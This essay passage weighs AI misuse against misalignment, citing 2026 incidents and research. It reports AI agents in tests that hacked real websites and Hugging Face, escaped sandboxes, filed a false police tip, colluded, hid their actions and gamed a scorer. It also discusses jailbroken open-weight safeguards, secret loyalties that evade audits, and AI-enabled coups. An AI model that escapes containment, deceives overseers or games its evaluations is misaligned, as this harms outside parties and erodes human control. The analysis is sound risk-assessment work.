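The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had disclosed similar problems, as had OpenAI. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

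Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment connected it to real systems. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

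In October, Anthropic disclosed a different set of unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted an invented tip, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring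 worked.

The next escape by an OpenAI model did even less damage than the false tip, but it was more worrying. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during an information-search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI had announced stronger containment and monitoring only a month earlier. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn writes that the pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and had tested the system for other weaknesses.

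### Cheating or loss of control

People disagree about how to classify the July incident. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider it the first real case of loss of control. OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagrees. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. "It's not gone rogue." He thinks the agent simply cheated. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments people had built.

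If the incident was an ordinary accident with a powerful tool, people intended every serious AI attack on record, and misuse has clearly come first. If it was misalignment, attacks from misuse and from misalignment began less than a year apart.

Woodward is right that nothing suggests the agents had a grudge or a secret plan of their own, but an AI can be misaligned without either if it does things its developers would not approve of. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another firm was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that the AI in the classic thought experiment about misalignment, which turns the whole world into paperclips because someone asked for as many as possible, is also doing what it was told.

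METR's findings, published a month after Woodward spoke, make his reading harder to defend. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into a particular program, but by the time of the attack, many had stopped trying to do that and were trying to fool the scorer instead.

Poor containment can't be the whole explanation either, because a better barrier would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face but wouldn't have stopped them from trying to get out. The Anthropic tests are more ambiguous because Claude had been given false information about where it was. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classifies them as malfunctions caused by misconfiguration.

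Anthropic tested this explanation by editing one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The company therefore calls its models' actions misaligned, but within "a narrow scope". Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its exercise and never hid what it had done. The OpenAI agents, however, coordinated with each other, and some tried to hide their actions.

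Whether the July incident was also a loss of control depends on how easily people could have stopped the agents. OpenAI could end the tests once it understood what was happening, but it couldn't have stopped the agents before then, and they had already been attacking outside systems for days. It seems fair to call this a brief loss of control that fell far short of a takeover.

The incident also bears on Barak's view that the misalignment of existing models is bounded. The agents' goal fits that view well, since cheating on a test is a narrow aim, but their cooperation fits it less well. Barak's plan to have AIs monitor one another depends on their not colluding. In July, agents with different tasks cooperated for days, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. A monitor with a different job might have behaved better, since these agents were all trying to fool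 the same scorer. But OpenAI had not meant them to cooperate at all.

### Dates, scale and harm

The table compares the main incidents. The September 2026 threat report doesn't give exact dates for every operation, so two rows give the whole period the report covers.

| Date | Incident | Who intended it | Scale | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Espionage with Claude Code | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 targets | Some break-ins succeeded |
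| December 2025 to August 2026 | Espionage in Ukraine and elsewhere | Suspected Russian state hackers | More than 20 organisations | Stolen email and over 300,000 identity records |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Data theft and extortion | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About 200 organisations through one break-in | Millions of payment card records from another |
| April to July 2026 | Claude's security tests | Nobody | Three organisations | Unauthorised access |
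| July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Nobody | About 700 agents | Some credentials and internal datasets |
| 18 July 2026 | False police tip | Nobody | One agent | None known |
| 20 September 2026 | Escape from an OpenAI test | Nobody | One agent | None known |

According to these dates, AIs were hacking on human orders about ten months before the attack on Hugging Face and eight months before an OpenAI agent first reached the internet in May.

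Misuse also seems to have needed less capable AI. The spies of September 2025 used models older than Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% time horizon METR put at 4.9 hours. The model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR's lowest estimate was about 11 hours. This fits the threshold claim, but attackers can only use the models they can get. They never had access to OpenAI's internal model, and Anthropic found no attacks that used its own strongest models, which have extra safeguards. Misuse would therefore involve weaker models even if both dangers started at the same level of ability. Small misaligned actions don't need a strong model either, since Haiku 4.5 took some and is one of Anthropic's weakest.

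So far misuse has done far more harm than misalignment. This is unsurprising, because spies and criminals chose the targets and wanted the data, while the misaligned agents were mostly trying to pass a test. This record is weak evidence about which danger will be larger once a misaligned system pursues a goal with higher stakes.

### Incidents that nobody reports

The gap of eight to ten months may partly reflect when companies started looking. Anthropic had been publishing reports on misuse since at least March 2025. The large searches for misaligned behaviour began only after OpenAI discovered the July attack. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

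Underreporting makes a danger seem to start later, as well as making it look smaller. If each incident has a one in ten chance of becoming public, the first public incident will on average be the tenth to happen, compared with the second if the chance is one in two. Whichever danger companies report less will therefore seem to have started later than it did.

Companies have more reason to keep quiet about misalignment than about misuse, because a misalignment report shows that they couldn't control their own product, while a misuse report shows them catching criminals. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require developers to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion, so OpenAI did not have to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

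Outsiders have found some incidents that companies missed or didn't mention. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 messages on a German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Over six weeks, the agents had posted under 3,700 names about test answers and ways out of their restricted environment. In September, the research company Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th of that month. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about it.

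First accounts can also be badly wrong. People initially thought one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early reports also said the agents stole information that raised their scores, which later investigations contradicted.

Records of misuse are also incomplete. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that count includes only the accounts it caught on its own service. Nobody can watch what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. A skilled attacker can also make each request look innocent, or send the suspicious ones to another model. In one of the biology cases, a reseller sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. The victim of a hack often can't tell whether the hacker used AI.

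Other biases exaggerate the problem. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Most of the known misalignment incidents happened in tests where developers had relaxed the safeguards and told models to hack something, which ordinary users rarely do. The false police tip came from a different kind of test. Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, though its search may have missed some.

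These biases could add months to the gap or remove it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. With a few years of consistent records, researchers could at least compare how fast misuse and misalignment incidents are increasing.

### From small incidents to catastrophes

None of these incidents is known to have caused 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, the Belfer Center's threshold for a major terrorist attack. Misuse and misalignment incidents were both happening by the summer of 2026, sometimes in the same month and with models from the same company, which makes it hard to believe in a long period of misuse that ends before misalignment starts. But the order in which small incidents began doesn't show which catastrophe would come first, because misuse and misalignment incidents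 would have to change in different ways to become catastrophic.

Spies and extortionists already get what they want, and scaling up their work would mostly mean more stolen data. A catastrophe requires someone who wants mass death or disruption, and a biological one also requires the laboratory work that held back novices in the 2025 trial. The July agents were persistent and worked together well, but their goal was small, and OpenAI could end the attack by stopping the tests. To cause a catastrophe, a similar swarm would need a larger goal, or a much more destructive way of pursuing a small one, and it would have to keep running after people discovered it. Amodei warned in September 2026 that agents might be able to do this within six to twelve months.

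For now, misuse is also harder to stop once it starts than an attack by a misaligned model. After July, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had led the attack, but Anthropic could only ban the people it caught. The reseller in the biology case was back within days, and the Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. Misaligned agents are easier to stop only while they stay on computers that their developer can switch off, and OpenAI's improved containment had failed again by 20 September.

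## Whether the danger from small groups passes

The peak claim is that misuse is worst in the early years and misalignment then becomes the main danger. This can be true only if something makes misuse less dangerous again. People who hold the claim usually expect society to adapt, so that an ability that could be catastrophic when individuals and small groups first get it might be manageable a few years later.

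### Why rich developers come first

The hoped-for sequence starts with a few rich developers, who reach a dangerous ability before anyone else and keep the model on their own computers. Defenders then use the model, or at least learn from it what to prepare for. They repair software, watch sales of risky materials and build up supplies. Only afterwards does the ability become cheap enough for everyone. The time between its first appearance in a few controlled models and its general availability is the adaptation window. (The window is no protection against states or company insiders, who needn't wait for it to close.)

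Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the rich developers should come first. Their model relates the money a developer spends on training to the performance of the result:

**Performance = A(H(money spent))**

*H* converts money into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. *A* converts those operations into performance and improves as researchers find better training methods. An improvement in either lowers the price of a given performance, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Improvements also raise the performance that a given sum buys, so the biggest spenders move further ahead.

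The cost of training language models has fallen in a similar way. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on the first model that could guide someone through making a weapon, and costs keep falling tenfold every two years. A rival would need $1 million to match that model after four years and $10,000 after eight. By then, a leader still spending $100 million would have a far better model to use for defence.

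Pilz and colleagues describe several exceptions. Developers may not notice a dangerous ability until after they have released the model, which leaves no window. Some specialised biology models need little computing power, so a small group might train one early. Performance can also reach a ceiling, where leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up. Advice to attackers could have such a ceiling, because once a model gives a novice all the help that advice can give, a better model adds nothing.

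Open-weight models are the most important exception. Someone who can download a model doesn't have to pay to train it, so the window lasts only until some well-funded developer matches the leaders and publishes its model's weights.

### How long the window lasts

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best publicly available closed model had reached the same overall score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but those models do little to help outside defenders.

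The gap has been short since at least 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind, by Raschka's count. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026 they trailed closed models by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

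These figures overstate how much time defenders get, because they count back from the day of the comparison, while the head start ends earlier, when anyone can download the weights. GLM-5.3 came out in August, only four or five months after the closed models it resembled, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the open-weight Kimi model with Claude, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks.

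Open-weight models also cost less to run. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models solved every time. On another set of tasks, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. At 28 cents each, someone with $1,000 could attempt more than 3,500 such tasks.

### Adapting to AI that everyone has

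If anyone can soon run a dangerous model, governments could try to stop it from spreading or prepare for when it does. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner argues for preparing. She agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that some would try. But she thinks trying to keep dangerous abilities from them indefinitely would fail and would require ever more intrusive controls.

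Toner's argument depends on the difference between the most advanced AI and AI with a fixed level of ability. Governments can keep track of the most advanced AI because only a few enormous computing centres can train it. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, and AI with that ability gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

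Model weights are files that people can copy, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that this physical bottleneck made nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. Even so, it took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation.

Toner calls the window an "adaptation buffer" and would treat it as a deadline for building defences. She supports delaying the spread of dangerous models for a while to lengthen the window, and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that work on defences can start sooner.

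*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to list the possible defences by dividing the route to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Refusal training and limits on access act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through what the paper calls avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, better detection of intruders would make attempts harder, AI-assisted security would make them less likely to succeed, and spare equipment would restore power sooner.

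They expect controls on models to work less well as more developers become able to train dangerous ones, because some developers will release theirs without safeguards. They take encouragement from Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped to reduce pedestrian deaths. But those deaths came a few at a time over decades, which gave people a chance to learn from them, whereas defences against a catastrophic attack have to work the first time.

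Governments have begun to accept that these abilities will spread. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept from malicious people.

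### What defenders did with one window

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April 2026. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, which has comparably strong abilities, came out in August.

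Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The delay achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a nonprofit had got similar results with the earlier GLM-5.2. That model refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

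So defenders had a head start, but it lasted less than five months. Once they find a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking under two days and costing about $1,000 each time. Firefox updates weekly, so if a fix is published just after one update, attackers could have a working attack five days or more before users receive the fix.

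The same method failed against Google's Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying. Their attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, undisclosed flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The experiment helped defenders too, but it shows that attackers and defenders are racing over days as well as months.

### A worked example

Suppose a closed model becomes dangerous in both hacking and biology on the same day. An open-weight model matches it in hacking after six and a half months, according to the late-2026 figures. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for biology, so this example uses the overall lag of three months. Hackers can then act almost at once, while a biological attacker needs another year of laboratory work.

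The table shows how long society would go without each defence. All the times in the second column are invented except the weekly browser update.

| Defence | Time to put in place | Time until needed | Months without it | Months without it if work starts a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser update | 1 week | 6.5 months | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing a hospital's outdated software | 24 months | 6.5 months | 17.5 | 5.5 |
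| Screening by every seller of synthetic DNA | 18 months | 3 months | 15 | 3 |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | 24 months | 15 months | 9 | 0 |

DNA screening has to work when the attacker orders materials, but nobody needs the protective equipment until the attack. Because the laboratory work is slow, defenders get an extra year to build the stockpile but no extra time to set up screening. Measuring each lag at the release of the weights would shorten the windows by another one or two months.

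Keeping the weights closed for three more months would shorten each of the three gaps by three months. Starting a year early would shorten two of them by a year and eliminate the third, so on these numbers early warning helps more than a short delay. But warnings can fail. Z.ai wrote in its description of *GLM-5.3* that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and most forecasters were wrong by years about when AI would match virologists.

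Toner thought that the window had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. Open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, so they should by now have overtaken the closed models of mid-2025. Those closed models gave novices no clear benefit in the laboratory trial, so this window may have closed without much harm, though the next one may not.

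### Hacking and biology compared

Patching software is easier than vaccinating people. Once a company has written a fix, it can send copies to millions of computers at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured, then given to millions of people one at a time.

Better AI may not be enough to defend against biological attacks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model. They name biotechnology as a field where attack may have a large advantage over defence.

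The need for materials and equipment does limit biological attackers, however. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends nine measures, including limiting access to the riskiest biological data, making materials harder to get and looking for signs of misuse. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, writes that RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent. An attacker has less reason to start an outbreak that hospitals can quickly contain. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

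Some biological defences also last. Protective equipment works against many pathogens, including ones nobody has invented yet, and so might broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, which Toner mentions as a possible defence. A software fix usually removes only one flaw, and the next AI model may find others. Biological defences take longer to build but may need building only once, while cybersecurity needs constant work. The danger from small groups could therefore pass in biology, if governments pay for the defences, but continue in hacking at a level society can tolerate.

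Defenders also get more practice against hacking than against biological attacks. Companies face hacking attempts every day and can see which defences fail. Biological attacks are so rare that a country might discover only during an epidemic that its screening or stockpiles were inadequate.

### Reasons the danger might not pass

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument for lasting danger in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white balls, which are beneficial, or grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have made them from common materials.

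Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, or solve problems that require worldwide cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. One remedy Bostrom examines is constant surveillance of everyone, the kind of measure Toner wants to avoid.

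Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. AI makes the hypothesis more pressing, because AI that speeds up science would lead to any dangerous technologies being discovered sooner. The hypothesis also challenges the hope that society can adapt, since some technologies may have no affordable defence, however long society has to prepare.

Even a small yearly risk of catastrophe makes one likely eventually if the risk never falls. Forecasters put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% for the period before AI matched virologists and 1.5% for the period after. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 14% at the lower rate and about 53% at the higher rate.

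A new dangerous ability can also arrive before society has adapted to the last one. If one appears every year and each takes 15 months to defend against, attackers always have at least one undefended ability. If each takes three months, they have one for a quarter of the time. Faster AI progress makes this worse, because abilities arrive more often while hospitals and factories still take as long to change. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats and possible loss of control all arrived within a few years.

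Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, but its developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced its model's ability to write working attacks. The model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. Z.ai built *GLM-5.3* from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. A small group probably couldn't afford the same training now, but the cost will fall, and the older model's weights will still be available. Defenders who had prepared only for what GLM-5.2 could do in June would then be underprepared.

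### Whether trustworthy AI would close the window

More advanced AI might solve the problem by making defence much faster. The leading developers would have better models than small groups, and enough computing power to run far more copies. Their AI systems could check all important software for flaws, look for early signs of an outbreak and design treatments. If AI cut the time to replace the hospital's software from 24 months to four, the hospital would finish before the open-weight model arrived.

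Toner thinks this could partly work in some cases, but treats it as only one part of adaptation. A hospital still has to buy the new software and train its staff, and a factory still has to make the masks. Someone also has to pay to protect organisations that can't afford it, such as small water companies, and an attacker can choose whichever target has adapted least.

The defence also depends on alignment. An AI system that protects a country's software needs access to that software, and one that responds to attacks within seconds has to act before a person can approve each step. If the system is misaligned, it can use that access to hide flaws and exploit them later, and people would have given it much of what a takeover requires.

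People can still get some help from an AI model they don't fully trust, as long as they can check its work faster than attackers can act. They can test a proposed software fix, for example, and a vaccine goes through clinical trials whether a person or an AI designed it. Checking gets harder as the work gets more complicated, and there is little time for it when attackers can act within days.

This dependence creates a problem for the peak claim. If advanced AI is trustworthy enough to run society's defences, the danger from small groups may well pass, but people will also have solved much of the misalignment problem that was supposed to come next. If it isn't, handing over the defences would be reckless, and misuse would remain dangerous while the risk of takeover grew. Misuse could fade first and misalignment replace it as the main danger only if society protected itself largely with ordinary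 measures and AI whose work people can still check.

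## Misuse by states and powerful insiders

A government, an army or an AI company can use a dangerous ability while it is still too expensive for a small group. These institutions gain from better AI because it frees them from depending on people whose help they used to need. That gain grows as AI becomes able to do more of those people's work, so this kind of misuse doesn't fit well with the claim that misuse peaks early.

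In his January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that small groups can cause destruction if attacking is much easier than defending, so the main worry is how many such groups exist, whereas seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the worry is whoever is already strongest. He thinks people should worry about misuse for seizing power, "likely substantially more so" than about misuse by small groups.

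### Orders that somebody has to carry out

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to obey, officials to do the paperwork and technicians to keep the power on. Any of them may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could remove this check. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. With enough AI of this kind, a few people could do work that used to take thousands of willing helpers. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try to seize power this way, and that an attempt could succeed even in an established democracy.

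A little arithmetic shows why the number of helpers matters. If an illegal order needs *n* people, and each independently has a probability *p* of blocking or exposing it, then:

**Chance that nobody stops it = (1 − p)^n**

Suppose each person involved independently has a 2% chance of stopping the order. With 200 people, the chance that nobody stops it is about 2%. With 50 people it is 36%, and with ten it is 82%. Replacing 150 of the 200 people with AI would therefore make success about twenty times as likely, even though 50 people would still be involved.

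Replacing people with AI weakens the check on leaders only if the AI obeys the person giving the order. The first risk in the Forethought report is therefore a workforce of AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders. Systems that do a ministry's work could be designed to answer to the law, to several offices at once, or to the head of state alone. A leader who is buying the systems is well placed to influence that choice.

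The second risk is a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve its institution but works for somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that existing models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for an attacker, but may soon gain them. They consider all the main defences underdeveloped. In an early experiment reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only test models from outside rarely detected a hidden loyalty, while checks on the training data found it reliably. Those checks offer less protection if the insider responsible controls them.

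An insider who gives a model a secret loyalty is misusing it, but for everyone else at the company the model is misaligned, because it pursues an aim that the company never intended. Like any other scheming model, it must be able to hide its aim from its overseers and keep working towards it in many different situations. So the most sophisticated form of this misuse probably can't arrive much earlier than dangerous scheming by misaligned models.

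The third risk is exclusive access to the best systems. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) expects this access to be temporary because rivals, and then open-weight models, have so far caught up within months. But it argues that as these abilities spread, targeted political disruption also takes fewer people. A lead could also become more valuable without getting longer. To take an invented figure, if AI progress became twelve times as fast, a three-month lead would equal three years of progress at the old pace. In his June essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in October was about twofold.

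### What coups and secret programmes show

In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and several other senior officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power. They formally commanded nearly all the armed force in the country, but the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could remove the check that such refusals provide. In June, Amodei warned that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

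One refusal isn't always enough to stop an order. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army went in anyway. The formula above assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers watch one another. The check is stronger than the formula suggests when a refusal spreads, and weaker when everyone expects the others to obey.

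The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. Plotters often fail to get the cooperation they need, then, but they also often get it. (The plots that people abandoned because they expected no support aren't in the count, so the check is probably stronger than these figures suggest.)

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) connects AI to research on coups, drawing on Milan Svolik's explanation of why rulers both need and fear their own armed forces. AI could ease that fear, but it would also make the ruler depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A company that could switch off an army's AI would have some of the power over the ruler that generals used to have.

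Rulers have traditionally protected themselves by dividing force between rival organisations, such as an army and a presidential guard. Erica De Bruin found that this makes seizing power harder. Dividing computing systems in a similar way would help only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery. If an army and a national guard ran on the same company's model, one person could take control of both, even if they had separate commanders.

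The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Needing so many people didn't prevent the illegal project, though one of them did eventually expose it. A programme in which AI did most of the research would have far fewer potential defectors.

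This history supports the mechanism but suggests that its effect depends on the country. A dictatorship whose officials already obey gains less from replacing them. The effect is probably greatest in democracies, where more of the people involved would object.

### Amodei's list of culprits

Amodei describes four tools that a government could use to gain or keep power. Huge swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and follow the country's own citizens. AI surveillance could read a whole population's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Personalised propaganda could influence people's opinions over months or years. An AI strategist, or "virtual Bismarck", could advise the government on how best to use the other three.

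He ranks the possible culprits by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have laws against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those laws. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they could seize the computers and run powerful models on them.

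Amodei lists AI companies fourth, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. They control data centres, train the best models and know most about using them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so it would be illegal, or at least very suspicious, for them to build most of the four tools. But a company could use its own products to manipulate its users. In June Amodei added historical examples of companies that captured a state or acted like one, including the East India Company and some American firms of the Gilded Age.

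The ranking has critics. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that foreign governments should be judged by whether they are aggressive beyond their borders, and that being autocratic at home doesn't make them so. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. He also has a commercial interest in the ranking, because he wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and to supply its defence agencies with AI, which Anthropic sells. His inclusion of companies in the ranking is more persuasive because it goes against that interest.

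He fears that democracies could have too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. An expert told Salon (2026) that American policy makes humans responsible for "maintaining appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. A single commander might satisfy that wording, so it does little to ensure that using these weapons requires many people's cooperation.

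### Weapons that take years to build

States can also misuse AI to make weapons and fight wars. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin (2024) sorts eight kinds of AI-enabled weapons by when they might arrive.

| Timing | Weapons | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | AI can supply missing expertise or do the work in software |
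| Intermediate, more than five years away | Autonomous drones, automated strategic command, faster weapons research | Development and military procurement are slow |
| Long term | Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons, orbital weapons | Manufacturing and physical obstacles remain |

The near-term weapons are the ones that small groups might also use. Most of the others need factories, budgets and armies, and this forecast, published in October 2024, puts them after late 2029. If METR's faster trend continued, AI would be able to do month-long tasks before then, in 2027 or 2028. Nobody knows whether a takeover needs more autonomy than that, but the forecast gives no reason to expect state misuse to be over before misalignment becomes dangerous.

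Martin considers war the biggest threat from misuse. In one scenario, an automated monitoring system mistakes a Russian military exercise for an attack, and NATO strikes first, starting an accidental war. During the Cold War, human judgement stopped several false alarms from becoming wars, but faster automated warfare would leave less time for it. He rates this scenario five out of ten for plausibility and seven for severity. He rates a deliberate war over Taiwan, fought with weapons worse than nuclear ones, four for plausibility and nine for severity. He says the scores come from intuition, so they show little more than which scenarios deserve further study.

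In the report's scenarios, misuse becomes the main concern only if AI improves gradually enough for people to remain in charge for years and is either fairly well aligned or has little autonomy. Martin doubts that limited AI tools would produce fundamental breakthroughs in weapons, and his "gut feeling" is that AI capable of those would make misalignment the bigger worry. On this view, the worst state weapons would arrive in the same period as the risk of AI takeover.

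Governments also have to want the weapons. State interest in biological weapons is generally low, because they are slow and unpredictable and could infect the attacker's own population. Even so, 15 countries are known to have had programmes in the twentieth century. Martin cites the Soviet programme as an example of a country investing for decades in weapons of doubtful military value.

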